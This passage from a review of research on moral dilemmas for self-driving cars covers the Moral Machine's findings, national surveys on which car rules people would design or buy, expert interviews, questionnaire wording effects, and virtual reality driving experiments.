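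For each attribute, the researchers estimated an "average marginal component effect", the difference between two probabilities. For age, this was the probability that users spared a young group minus the probability that they spared an elderly one. The software had chosen the other features at random, so their influence averaged out over millions of decisions. The researchers gave extra weight to combinations the software had shown less often. They also compared passengers with pedestrians only in scenarios without signals, since passengers cannot cross illegally.

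The effect for age was 0.49. Because each of these scenarios set a younger group against an older one, the two probabilities add up to 1. Users therefore spared the younger group about 74.5 percent of the time and the older group about 25.5 percent. The effect for staying on course was 0.06, which means users chose to stay on course about 53 percent of the time and to swerve about 47 percent. The table lists the attributes from the strongest effect to the weakest.

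| Attribute | Whom or what users favoured |
|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets |
| Number | More characters over fewer |
| Age | The young over the elderly |
| Law | Pedestrians crossing legally over those crossing illegally |
| Social status | Executives over homeless people |
| Fitness | Fit people over large people |
| Gender | Women over men |
| Position | Pedestrians over passengers |
| Intervention | Staying on course over swerving |

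The order of these effects partly reflects the study's design. The main analysis included no scenarios in which, for example, everyone on both sides was a woman, so that gender could not affect the choice. Awad and colleagues expected that including enough such scenarios would halve the effects of gender, age, fitness, status and species, leave the effect of number unchanged, and strengthen the effect of law and the last two effects in the table.

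The researchers also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. The probability of sparing a girl was 0.15 higher than that of sparing the adult, and the probability of sparing a cat was 0.16 lower. The baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman were the most likely to be spared, while the criminal was less likely to be spared than the dog.

Nearly half a million users answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these traits reversed a preference. For example, both men and women tended to spare women, though the tendency was stronger among women. The users were volunteers, mostly men in their twenties and thirties with a university education.

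To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 respondents and described each by its nine effects, adjusted to a common scale. A program then merged the most similar countries into groups, merged those groups into larger ones, and so on. Three large clusters emerged:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** many East Asian and Islamic countries, including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.
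- **Southern:** Latin America, along with France and some places with historical ties to it.

The clusters differed mainly in the strength of their preferences. The preferences for the young and for people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had an unusually strong preference for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. All three clusters had a weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and a moderate one for people who cross legally.

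Some differences between countries correlated with culture and wealth. Users in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the larger group, and users in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare people who crossed illegally. Where incomes were more unequal, users distinguished more between rich and poor characters. These correlations suggest that users weren't just clicking at random, but they don't establish what causes the differences.

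The country scores on the project's website are relative. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) explains that the site rescales each preference so that the country with the weakest one scores 0 and the country with the strongest scores 1. Respondents in a country that scores 0 for sparing the young may still choose to spare them most of the time. That paper and *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) judge AI models against the original human answers, so recent Moral Machine research does not always involve new human respondents.

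### Designing a car and buying one in China

Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, tested the gap between what people approve of and what they would buy. In the study, 460 people in China read about a car whose brakes have failed as it carries its owner towards five pedestrians. Swerving would save the five but kill either the owner or one other pedestrian. For each of four rules, the respondents said whether they would design a car to follow it and whether they would buy such a car.

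The first rule sacrifices the few to save the many. The second is a version of Leben's maximin, which minimises the highest risk of death that anyone faces. The third always protects the owner. The fourth, a mixed rule, puts the owner's safety before pedestrians' but saves the larger group when only pedestrians are in danger.

| Rule | Would design it | Would buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Save the many | 55.65% | 44.13% |
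| Maximin | 58.26% | 55.65% |
| Protect the owner | 39.13% | 41.52% |
| Mixed | 83.91% | 77.39% |

The gap is largest for saving the greater number, which 53 fewer people would choose when buying a car than when designing one. Protecting the owner is the only rule that more people would choose when buying, but the difference is 11 people and could easily be chance.

The support for the mixed rule is odd. When the owner's life conflicts with those of pedestrians, the mixed rule does exactly what the owner-protecting rule does, yet almost twice as many people would buy a car that follows it. Respondents may have valued its protection of pedestrians in other emergencies or reacted to the way Sui described the two rules. Sui interprets the result as a wish to balance self-sacrifice against reducing harm. But the mixed rule never sacrifices the owner, so it achieves that balance only across different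 kinds of emergency.

When respondents made their final choice of one car to buy, 69 percent picked the mixed rule. Another 45 people gave their own answers, and 11 of them wanted cars to avoid such dilemmas altogether by driving more slowly or breaking down less often.

### Passengers, pedestrians and onlookers

A car buyer imagines sitting in the car, but is a pedestrian at other times. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) tested how much the imagined position affects people's judgments. In four online experiments in Germany, they randomly assigned each participant to judge as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Participants saw sketches of a car that had to hit either an obstacle, killing everyone inside, or whoever was on the road, and had 15 seconds to decide each case.

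In the first two experiments, 325 people recruited mainly around a university and 365 from an online panel considered whether to sacrifice one passenger to save one, two, five or ten pedestrians. People in the pedestrian role were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, followed by observers and then people in the passenger role. Willingness rose in every role as the number of pedestrians grew. Even in the passenger role, most people would sacrifice the passenger to save two or more pedestrians.

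The next two experiments, with 312 and 388 people, reversed the numbers, so the choice was between saving one pedestrian and saving up to ten passengers. Support for saving the pedestrian fell as the number of passengers rose, including among people in the pedestrian role, though they still supported it most.

People might claim they would sacrifice themselves because it sounds noble. To check, Mayer and colleagues asked another 1,380 people to imagine being a lone pedestrian in the path of a car with five passengers. About a third answered directly whether the car should sacrifice the five passengers to save the pedestrian, and 41.0 percent of that group said yes.

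The others answered in a way that concealed their opinion. Some of them saw that statement next to a second one, "I was born in November or December". They said only whether they agreed with both or neither, or with exactly one. Nobody could work out an individual's opinion, but German birth records put the probability of a birthday in those months at p = 0.158. If q is the share of people who want the car to save them, the share answering "both or neither" should be

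q · p + (1 − q) · (1 − p)

If 56.8 percent give that answer, for example, q is about 40 percent. The remaining participants saw the opposite statement about their birthday, which let the researchers check whether people had followed the instructions. The combined estimate for the two concealed groups was 40.1 percent, almost the same as in the direct group. A wish to impress the researchers therefore does not explain why about 60 percent chose to sacrifice themselves. They may still have been wrong about what they would want in a real emergency.

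People's choices depend on how long they have to think as well as on their position. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven studies with more than ten thousand decisions. Participants sacrificed the passenger instead of the pedestrian more often under time pressure, and moved towards saving the greater number when they had more time.

### What experts say when the details change

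The people who design and regulate self-driving cars have more influence on these rules than the average respondent. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 of them, mostly from Western countries. Thirty-three had worked directly on developing self-driving cars, ten had more general experience in AI or automation, and three worked for regulators.

Each expert considered two dilemmas. In the first, a car rounds a blind bend and has to hit one of two pedestrians. The interviewers initially gave no details about the pedestrians and asked what the expert would want to know, without suggesting any attributes. In the second, a boulder falls in front of the car, which can either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then tried to change the expert's mind by altering the story, for example by adding people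 to one side, making someone a child or pregnant, or placing a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road.

Eight experts changed their opinion in both dilemmas, six only in the first, two only in the second, and 13 in neither. Eleven wavered without settling on a new answer, and six avoided the question. One of those six objected that a car has more than two options and should distribute risk according to several principles.

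Seventeen experts cited the number of lives, though not always because they thought more lives mattered more. One argued that a group's movements are harder to predict than one person's, so it is safer to steer away from the group. Another rejected counting lives, comparing it to killing a healthy patient for organs that could save ten others.

Ten experts gave priority to the rules of the road. Some of them would keep the car off the pavement no matter how many passengers died, because the pedestrian had a right to be there. Ten appealed to responsibility, and eight experts cited it when they refused to change their answer about the boulder. One said that the occupant "has decided to take the risk of traveling", while the pedestrian had not. Kauppinen similarly argues that people who choose to travel by car should bear more of the danger. The Moral Machine largely left this consideration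 out, since the website varied whether pedestrians crossed legally but did not cover who had created the risk.

Five experts cared about whether the people involved were good or valuable to society, and three insisted on protecting the occupant. Each interview followed its own course, so these counts can't be read as votes, and Milford and colleagues could not work out whether experts cared more about numbers or rules.

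### Where the answers agree and differ

Support for saving the larger group was found in every country studied, but its level varied. It was 76 percent in the American survey with ten lives against one, about 60 percent among Germans who imagined dying to save five, and 56 percent among Chinese respondents designing a car that could save five. These figures can't be used to rank the countries because the questions differed in the number of lives, the respondent's role and the wording.

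The studies disagree most about whether to sacrifice one passenger to save one pedestrian. Only 23 percent of the American respondents would do so, whereas most of the Germans would, except those in the passenger role in one experiment. Users of the Moral Machine only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians. When the numbers are equal, people may respond more to the role they imagine themselves in or to how the researchers present the crash. Designers therefore can't get a consistent answer from these studies about how much a passenger's life should count relative to a pedestrian's.

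The studies also differ on which car people would buy. American respondents clearly preferred the car that protects its passengers, but slightly fewer Chinese respondents would buy that car than one that saves the greater number. In both studies, people were less willing to buy a car that might sacrifice them than to approve of one.

Respect for traffic rules recurs in the Moral Machine, the reanalysis by Li and colleagues, and the expert interviews. Age was among the strongest influences on the Moral Machine's users, though its influence was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. However, age was not among the five main themes that Milford and colleagues found in the experts' reasons.

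## How far can questionnaire answers be trusted?

Answers about crash dilemmas depend partly on people's moral views and partly on how researchers ask the question. To separate the two, researchers change one feature of a questionnaire and see whether the answers change. They have varied the choices offered, the certainty of the outcomes, the time limit and the role respondents imagine themselves in.

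### Letting people choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine's users tended to save women over men and executives over homeless people, but they always had to pick one of two groups, so someone who thought gender should not count could not say so. Bigman and Gray (2020) gave people that option in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain eight questions about programming cars. The samples roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned 1,129 people to choose between two answers, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

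The answers to the two-option questions closely matched the Moral Machine's results. For example, 87.7 percent chose to save women over men. When a third option allowed treating men and women equally, 97.9 percent chose it.

These two results are compatible. A group of 100 people could all think a car should ignore a victim's gender, and 88 of them could still favour a woman to break a tie. Their answers to a two-option question would show an 88 percent preference for saving women.

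The Moral Machine researchers Awad, Dsouza and colleagues responded in the same issue of *Nature* with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They objected that the first two answers mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They pointed out that an equally accurate third answer would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

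Bigman and Gray had already run a second study, with 843 Americans, to test for this. In the reworded third answer, the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and social status (84.7 percent). But Awad and colleagues noted that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The wording may not explain the whole drop, because the second study's respondents also came from a different website and were not matched to the population.

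Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from a page that Moral Machine users could open after 13 decisions. It had nine sliders, one for each preference, and 585,531 users moved at least one. The middle of each slider gave both sides equal weight, and it was the most common position for gender, fitness, social status, passengers against pedestrians, and staying on course against swerving. The final positions for the other four preferences (species, number of lives, age and obeying the law) leaned clearly to one side. Social status was the only preference that was clear in users' earlier choices but not on the sliders.

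Each slider started at a position the website had estimated from the user's earlier answers. Someone who disagreed with the estimate might have moved the slider towards the middle and stopped too soon, so the results from this page probably understate support for equality. Even so, both research teams found that people generally prefer equal treatment across gender, fitness and status when they can express that preference. The teams disagree mainly about age.

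In Bigman and Gray's third study, 89.9 percent of 993 Americans preferred a car that uses only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also uses personal features. The second car used age, gender and status together, so respondents who wanted it to protect children had to accept the use of gender and status as well. The result therefore does not settle whether people want cars to take age into account.

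### Turning equal treatment into a rule

Even if everyone wants equal treatment, a car that can avoid hitting a woman only by swerving into a man still has to do one or the other. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "impartiality" better describes what people want. They take the term from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who considers a choice impartial if a certain kind of consideration doesn't influence it. Impartiality about gender rules out choosing by gender, but it doesn't determine where the car should go. That requires a further rule, such as staying on course, choosing at random or alternating between men and women from one crash to the next.

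These rules can have very different results. Suppose a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. Both die if the rule is always to stay on course, and both die a third of the time if the car draws lots among all three options. A rule of saving the most lives excludes staying on course but doesn't determine which way to swerve. Paulo and colleagues suggest combining the rules, so that the car draws lots only between the two swerves.

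One study tested three impartial rules on 102 people, each of whom judged nine versions of a dilemma. Support for the impartial answer was 76 percent when it meant staying on course, 67 percent when it meant choosing at random and 61 percent when it meant alternating. Support also depended on who was in danger. It was 90 percent when the choice was between a man and a woman, 74 percent when it was between a doctor and a homeless person, and only 41 percent when it was between a child and an elderly person, with the other 59 percent wanting to save the child.

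The sample was small, but the study helps with the dispute over wording. The answer for alternating mentioned killing as plainly as the other two, and most people still chose it. Staying on course may have done best because some people think it is worse to steer into someone than to fail to steer away, which is unrelated to impartiality.

### When nobody knows who will die

Most crash dilemmas tell respondents who will die for each action the car could take. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) replaced these certainties with probabilities in two experiments with 1,638 people. In the first experiment, as described in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (Kahl, 2021), a pedestrian appears in front of a car. If the car brakes and stays in its lane, it has a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of hitting the pedestrian. If it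 swerves, it will miss the pedestrian but may hit a bystander. Some respondents read that the chance of hitting the bystander was 50 percent, and others that it was unknown.

If the bystander's risk is 50 percent, a car that minimises expected harm should stay in its lane when the pedestrian's risk is 20 percent, swerve when it is 80 percent, and may do either when it is 50 percent. Respondents became more willing to swerve as the pedestrian's risk rose, but they leaned towards staying, including when the two risks were equal. According to a summary by Mobility Lab, a transport website, 66 percent wanted a self-driving car to swerve when the pedestrian's risk was higher than the bystander's, compared with 75 percent for a human driver. When the bystander's risk was unknown, about 70 percent preferred staying.

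Meder and colleagues concluded that people see staying in the lane and braking hard as a reasonable default, even when it does not minimise expected harm. In their second experiment, respondents judged a car that had already hit someone, and knowing about the collision affected their opinion of staying in the lane less than their opinion of swerving. A company that expects the public to judge it after a crash might therefore prefer this default.

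Respondents may also have doubted the probabilities. Kahl quotes an engineer, cited in the original paper, who says that a car has much more precise control when braking hard than when swerving. Someone who believes this might reject a swerve even if the stated probabilities favor it. The preference for staying would then reflect both a moral view and a belief about how cars handle, which engineers can check.

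Probabilities also matter when the choice is between a car's driver and pedestrians. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* found in experiments that people became more willing to save the pedestrians as the pedestrians' risk of injury increased, and that this risk usually did not have to be as high as the driver's for people to save them. A survey that offers only certain death on each side can't show how much risk to an occupant people would accept, which a designer needs to know.

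### Quick answers and imagined roles

Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues tested the effects of time pressure and perspective in the seven studies reported in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*. In the first, Americans chose whether a car should kill its only passenger or a single pedestrian, with either five or thirty seconds to answer. Of those given five seconds, 21.5 percent sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5 percent of those given thirty.

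The contrast was much larger when the car had two passengers and respondents imagined being the pedestrian. Only 4.3 percent sacrificed the pedestrian when they had to answer quickly, but 60 percent did when they had time to think. But each of these groups had only about 50 people. Frank and colleagues also excluded anyone in the slower groups who answered in less than seven seconds. The people who remained had chosen to think for longer and may have had different views to begin with.

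The seventh study avoided this problem by enforcing the time limits in a Danish laboratory and keeping everyone in the analysis. Time pressure still made people sacrifice the pedestrians less often, by 11 percentage points when they imagined being an observer or a pedestrian and by 3 points when they imagined being a passenger. This study supplied 10,752 of the project's more than 12,000 decisions, but they came from 128 people who made 84 each.

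Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, showed 406 people eight scenarios in which a car could continue towards pedestrians or swerve and endanger its passengers. Respondents could also answer "no preference". About half had 15 seconds per scenario, and the rest had no time limit. Overall, people chose to swerve 62.5 percent of the time, to continue 18.6 percent and "no preference" 18.9 percent.

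The time limit made little difference. People chose to swerve in 64 percent of their answers with the limit and 61 percent without it. The limit was fifteen seconds, about as long as people had needed in a trial run, so the pressure was mild. Even so, both studies found that people protect pedestrians more when hurried. Slower answers are probably the better guide to programming, since a programmer has months to decide, but hurried answers may be closer to what human drivers do.

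Respondents chose "no preference" far less often than Bigman and Gray's respondents had chosen equal treatment, partly because the scenarios varied only the number of people and the colour of the traffic light, and most people think these should count. The answer is also ambiguous, because someone who picks it may find the outcomes equally bad, want the car to choose at random or not want to decide.

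The effect of perspective is less consistent. In the Danish study, people with time to think sacrificed the pedestrians in 58 percent of cases when they imagined being a passenger and 43 percent when they imagined being a pedestrian. But each person played both roles and may have guessed that the researchers expected their answers to change. Mayer and colleagues gave each person only one role and also found a difference. Tolmeijer and colleagues did the same but found no significant difference. People chose to swerve in 63 percent of their answers as passengers and 64 percent as pedestrians.

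Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that their still pictures were less immersive than the virtual reality used in an earlier study. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mayer and colleagues also used pictures, as did Frank and colleagues. Who is driving may matter too. In one scenario in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, people's imagined role affected their judgments of a human driver but hardly affected those of a self-driving car.

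### Who answers, and how they want to appear

*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) points out that the Moral Machine's users chose to visit the website and could take part as often as they wished. A very large number of answers does not correct for this. Suppose 40 percent of the public would protect passengers, but 55 percent of the people who visit such a website would. A million visitors would give an estimate of 55 percent, which would be accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point for visitors but 15 points too high for the public.

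Bigman and Gray's results suggest that this bias was not severe, at least in the United States and Britain. Their respondents resembled the population much more closely than the Moral Machine's users did, yet gave similar answers when they had only two options. The Moral Machine's format therefore seems to have affected its results more than its mix of participants did. However, Bigman and Gray's sample somewhat under-represented people over 58, and 647 of the roughly 3,000 people who started the study failed attention checks.

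Respondents may also pick an answer because it makes them look good. They might well choose equal treatment for this reason, and Bigman and Gray acknowledge that people who discriminate in practice often say they believe in equality. Mayer and colleagues concealed individual answers when they asked about self-sacrifice, but none of the studies of equal treatment described here did so.

Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made users choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but this would not mean that people want racist cars. When someone's quick choices and considered opinions conflict, there is good reason to base a public rule on the considered opinions. A government or company has to defend the rule openly, and few people would defend a bias they are ashamed of.

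Stated willingness to use a self-driving car changes easily with new information. Tolmeijer and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to use one and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.56 after neutral technical descriptions, 0.43 after information about crashes, and 0.69 after information about benefits and about how often human drivers crash. Everyone read the descriptions in the same order, which may explain part of the change. Krügel adds that most respondents in this research had little experience of self-driving cars, and their views may change once they have some. The surveys described here were done before driverless taxis became common in American cities.

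### From an average to a particular crash

The Moral Machine's main results are averages over many kinds of crash, and an average can hide opposite preferences in different cases. Imagine a survey that asks whether to save a child or an elderly person. In half of its scenarios, both are crossing legally, and 90 percent of people save the child. In the other half, the child is crossing against the signal while the elderly person is crossing legally, and only 40 percent save the child. On average, people save the child 65 percent of the time. The Moral Machine's researchers would calculate the effect of age as 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.

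A programmer who turned this average into the rule "save the child" would go against the majority in every case of the second kind. The average also depends on how many scenarios of each kind the researchers include. If three-quarters of the scenarios showed the child crossing illegally, people would save the child 52.5 percent of the time and the effect would fall to 0.05, even though nobody had changed their mind.

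In the Moral Machine, the number of lives had a stronger effect on people's choices than age did, but a programmer can't infer from this ranking whether people would save two elderly people or one child. To find out, researchers would have to look at answers to that particular choice.

A rule also needs information that the car can obtain. As Tolmeijer and colleagues note, the Moral Machine's researchers acknowledged that their scenarios unrealistically assume the car recognises everyone with complete certainty. Cameras cannot show that a pedestrian is a doctor or an executive. Age is partly visible, but errors still matter. Suppose one pedestrian in 20 is a child, and software labels both children and adults correctly 90 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 pedestrians, it will label 45 children and 95 adults as children, so only about a third of those it labels as children will be children.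 A respondent who would save a child over an adult has not agreed to save someone who has a one-in-three chance of being a child.

### Which preferences survive a change of method

The preference for saving more lives is the most consistent across studies. In Bigman and Gray's first study, the question about numbers was the only one on which equal treatment was not the most common answer. The preference also appeared on the Moral Machine's sliders and in the experiments with time limits. When the car had a green light, Tolmeijer and colleagues' respondents chose to swerve 46 percent of the time if there were fewer pedestrians than passengers, and 66 percent of the time if there were more. In the Danish laboratory, increasing the number of passengers from one to four raised the share of people who sacrificed a pedestrian, for example from 40 percent to about 75 percent. But the number of extra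 lives that would justify killing a pedestrian varies with the time limit and the imagined role, so surveys are much better evidence that people prefer to save more lives than of exactly how many extra lives they require.

Studies using several methods also find respect for traffic rules, though people disagree about whether cars should enforce them. In Bigman and Gray's first study, the most common answer was to treat pedestrians the same whether or not they crossed legally, but in the second, 53.1 percent wanted to spare those who obeyed the law. The Danish participants were much more willing to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed on red. One of Frank and colleagues' online studies had found the opposite, probably because the picture did not make clear whether the red light was for the pedestrian or the car.

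Results for age depend heavily on the method. Most people preferred to save the young in the Moral Machine and in Paulo and colleagues' study, but 77 percent of Bigman and Gray's first sample and 61 percent of their second wanted cars to ignore age. Replacing one of two adult passengers with a child made no significant difference in Frank and colleagues' online study, but children did receive more protection in the laboratory. Preferences based on gender, fitness and social status mostly disappear when people can choose to have cars ignore those traits.

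The preference for staying in the lane was weak in the Moral Machine and clear in Meder and colleagues' experiments, where swerving endangered a bystander. Frank and colleagues found no sign of it when the choice was between a passenger and a pedestrian. About a quarter of their respondents sacrificed the pedestrian both when the car was heading for the pedestrian and when it was heading for a barrier that would kill the passenger. People may care about staying in the lane mainly when both possible victims are outside the car.

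Answers about how much a passenger's life should count against a pedestrian's are the least stable. When Frank and colleagues showed the passenger in the back instead of the front left seat, the share of people in the passenger role who sacrificed the pedestrian rose from 18 to 45 percent. The car had no driver in either picture, but people may have held the passenger in the "driver's seat" responsible for what the car did.

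## What do driving simulators and virtual reality add?

Driving simulators let researchers observe how people act in a simulated crash, while questionnaires record the opinions people give after reading a description of one. In a simulator, the participant sits in the driver's seat, sees people appear on the road ahead and has a few seconds to steer. Researchers record where the car goes. They can also measure how often participants steer the wrong way by mistake, whether participants tend to stay in their starting lane, and where they look.

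Researchers hope that simulators improve ecological validity, meaning how closely a study's conditions match the real-world situation being studied. Much of the research on crash dilemmas comes from one group at Osnabrück University in Germany, whose experiments share a basic design.

### Four seconds to change lanes

In the study reported in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018), participants wore a virtual reality headset and noise-cancelling headphones. They sat alone in a virtual car that drove at a constant 36 km/h. They could not brake, only switch between two lanes.

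Each trial began 160 to 200 metres before the obstacles, and the distance varied so that participants could not predict when they would appear. Fog hid everything more than 55 metres ahead. When people emerged from it in both lanes, the participant had four seconds to choose while the car covered 40 metres. A rising sound signalled that time was running out. At 15 metres the software took over the steering, because a late lane change might have let the car pass between the two groups. At 5 metres the screen went black for two seconds before the next trial. Participants never saw a collision or learned whether the people they hit had died.

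The dilemma exists only because the car has no brakes. A car travelling at 36 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, stops in about 12 metres. A real car that detected these people 55 metres away could stop more than 40 metres before reaching them.

### Giving every obstacle a value

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, used an earlier version of this design with 105 people, mostly students and visitors to a philosophy conference. For each trial, the software drew two obstacles from a set of 17 that included objects, animals, people and groups. Sometimes it left one lane empty. Each participant had nine trials with four seconds to decide and nine with one second.

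The researchers wanted to know whether a "value of life" model could describe the choices. Such a model gives every obstacle a single number, and the difference between two numbers determines how likely people are to spare one obstacle at the other's expense. Leaving out a slight general preference for one lane, the probability that a driver swerves is

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b − r))

Here a is the value of the obstacle straight ahead, b is the value of the one in the other lane, and r is the driver's reluctance to change lanes. When drivers had four seconds to decide, the estimated values were 2.76 for a boy and 2.12 for a man. If r is zero, the difference of 0.64 gives a 65.5 percent chance of sparing the boy. A simpler version of the model put r at 0.47. With that figure, a driver heading for the boy would swerve into the man 54 percent of the time, and a driver heading for the man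 would swerve into the boy 25 percent of the time.

To test the model, Sütfeld and colleagues repeatedly fitted it to nine-tenths of the trials and used it to predict the rest. It correctly predicted 91.6 percent of the slow choices. A more complicated model, with a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairs, correctly predicted only 89.3 percent, since each pair had appeared only about six times.

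This success is weak evidence about how people rank one person against another. A third model, with just five categories (nothing, objects, animals, people and groups), predicted 91.2 percent of choices. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from people preferring to hit an object rather than an animal, and an animal rather than a person. In the few trials that set a man against a woman, the values implied a 42 percent chance of hitting the man, but participants hit him in four out of five. The researchers had also excluded three people whose choices contradicted the model more than half of the time, which slightly inflates its accuracy.

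When participants had only one second to decide, the model's accuracy fell to 80.8 percent. Their mistakes probably explain much of the drop. When one lane was empty, participants hit the only obstacle in 2.8 percent of slow trials and 12.0 percent of fast ones, and no model of people's values can predict a wrong key press. The total range of the values also shrank by half. If the gap between the boy and the man also halved, the chance of sparing the boy would fall from 65.5 to 58 percent. Sütfeld and colleagues could not tell whether hurried people had weaker preferences or just made more errors.

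They concluded that an algorithm may be preferable to a human driver when time is short. That is reasonable as far as consistency goes, but software would also apply a bad rule consistently.

A single scale of value can also have effects that its designers don't want. In *Ethische Fragen künstlicher intelligenter Systeme am Beispiel von autonomen Fahrzeugen*, a set of slides on the group's research, König reports that adding an animal to one side influenced otherwise balanced choices between people. If a dog has any positive value on the scale, it can break a tie between two human lives. A programmer who adopted the scale would have to decide whether to allow that.

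### Numbers, age, pavements and self-sacrifice

The Osnabrück group's next experiment tested particular moral considerations. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) and a paper by Bergmann and colleagues both report on it, so their results are not independent evidence. The group tested 216 people at the university, the city hall and a vehicle inspection office, and analysed the choices of 189, whose average age was 24. All the virtual people were male, so that their gender could not affect the results.

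| Choice | What participants did |
|---|---|
| One man or a group of two, four or six | 95.4% spared the group |
| A child or a standing adult or elderly man | about 90% spared the child |
| An adult or an elderly man | 72% spared the younger man |
| Two men on the road or one on the pavement | 85% drove onto the pavement |
| Three to seven men on the road or one on the pavement | about 92% drove onto the pavement |
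| Two men or the driver | 52% sacrificed themselves |
| Five to seven men or the driver | about 70% sacrificed themselves |

The pavement made surprisingly little difference to participants' choices. Although they heard and felt the virtual car tilt as it mounted the kerb, only 2.6 percent never drove onto the pavement. This seems to contradict the experts who told Milford and colleagues that a pedestrian on the pavement has a right to be there. But participants were given no reason why the men were on the road. They might have chosen differently if they had been told that the men had run out recklessly, and Bergmann and colleagues suggest testing this.

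The two papers differ in how they interpret trials that included a kneeling man as tall as the child. Faulhaber and colleagues used him to check whether people spared children merely because they looked small. Bergmann and colleagues treated him as more likely to be seriously injured, because his head was lower. Participants spared him over a standing man 62 percent of the time, which fits either explanation. When the choice was between him and a child, 79 percent spared the child, so neither size nor posture accounts for most of the preference for children.

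In the self-sacrifice trials, one lane led into a chasm. Faulhaber and colleagues found that a threshold between four and five lives best fitted the average choices, and concluded that people are consistently willing to sacrifice themselves to save five or more. The individual choices that Bergmann and colleagues report don't support this. In their data, 39 percent of participants always drove into the chasm and 20 percent never did. Another 17 percent did so only when the group they would save was large enough, and the rest followed no clear pattern. The threshold describes an average across these different kinds of people, and only 3.7 percent, or seven people, switched between four and five.

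Some participants also said afterwards that they had driven into the group to stop the car, thinking it was too slow to kill anyone. They believed they were choosing between injuring other people and dying in the chasm themselves. The smallest group in these trials was two, so the experiment didn't test the choice between one passenger and one pedestrian, on which questionnaires disagree most.

### Does the headset change the answer?

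The Osnabrück experiments found preferences much like those in the Moral Machine, with people favoring more lives over fewer and the young over the old. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) tested directly whether the method matters by giving people the same kinds of choices in different formats.

In their first study, 43 people used a headset and 42 used an ordinary monitor. Everyone made 20 choices in a realistic street scene and 20 in a format that replaced the scene with words and simple symbols on a grey background. The headset users had about four seconds per choice, and the monitor users had no time limit. Each lane contained a single person or animal, or nothing. In the second study, 93 people used headsets for both formats, with either about four seconds or between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds to decide.

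Participants made similar choices throughout, sparing children in about 90 percent of cases, women in about 60 percent and elderly people in about 10 percent. The clearest difference was that they spared elderly people more often in realistic scenes than when the choices were described in words, though only the second study provided strong evidence of this. The word "elderly" may draw attention only to age. Another possible explanation is that the virtual elderly people looked too young, since some participants said they needed longer to tell them from other adults.

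Severe time pressure weakened the influence of age, as it had in the 2017 experiment. Again, the researchers could not tell whether participants had made errors or had run out of time to think.

Headset and monitor users made similar choices, but the headset may still have had an effect. On the model's scale, the preference for children measured 9.5, and the headset could have changed it by anywhere from −2.3 to 4.4. That rules out a reversal but not a moderate change. Only the headset users had a time limit, so the effects of the headset and the time limit could have cancelled out. Every choice was between single victims, so the study did not test whether a headset affects people's willingness to sacrifice themselves or to drive onto a pavement.

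### What people say and what they do

Other dilemmas show a much bigger difference between judgement and behaviour. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviewed 29 papers, 26 of which reported experiments. The largest gaps appear in the footbridge version of the trolley problem. In a study by Kathryn Francis and colleagues, 70 percent of participants in virtual reality pushed a person off the bridge, but only 10 percent of those who read a description said they would. Each group had 20 people. A later experiment with 107 people found a much smaller gap, 43 percent against 31 percent.

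The evidence is mixed on whether virtual reality changes people's choices in the ordinary trolley problem. In one study, the same 40 people chose to save the larger group 95 percent of the time in virtual reality and 76 percent of the time on paper. In another study, with 293 people, about 90 percent did so in virtual reality, which is close to what surveys find. The method seems to matter least in driving dilemmas, although the main evidence for this is the comparison by Sütfeld and colleagues.

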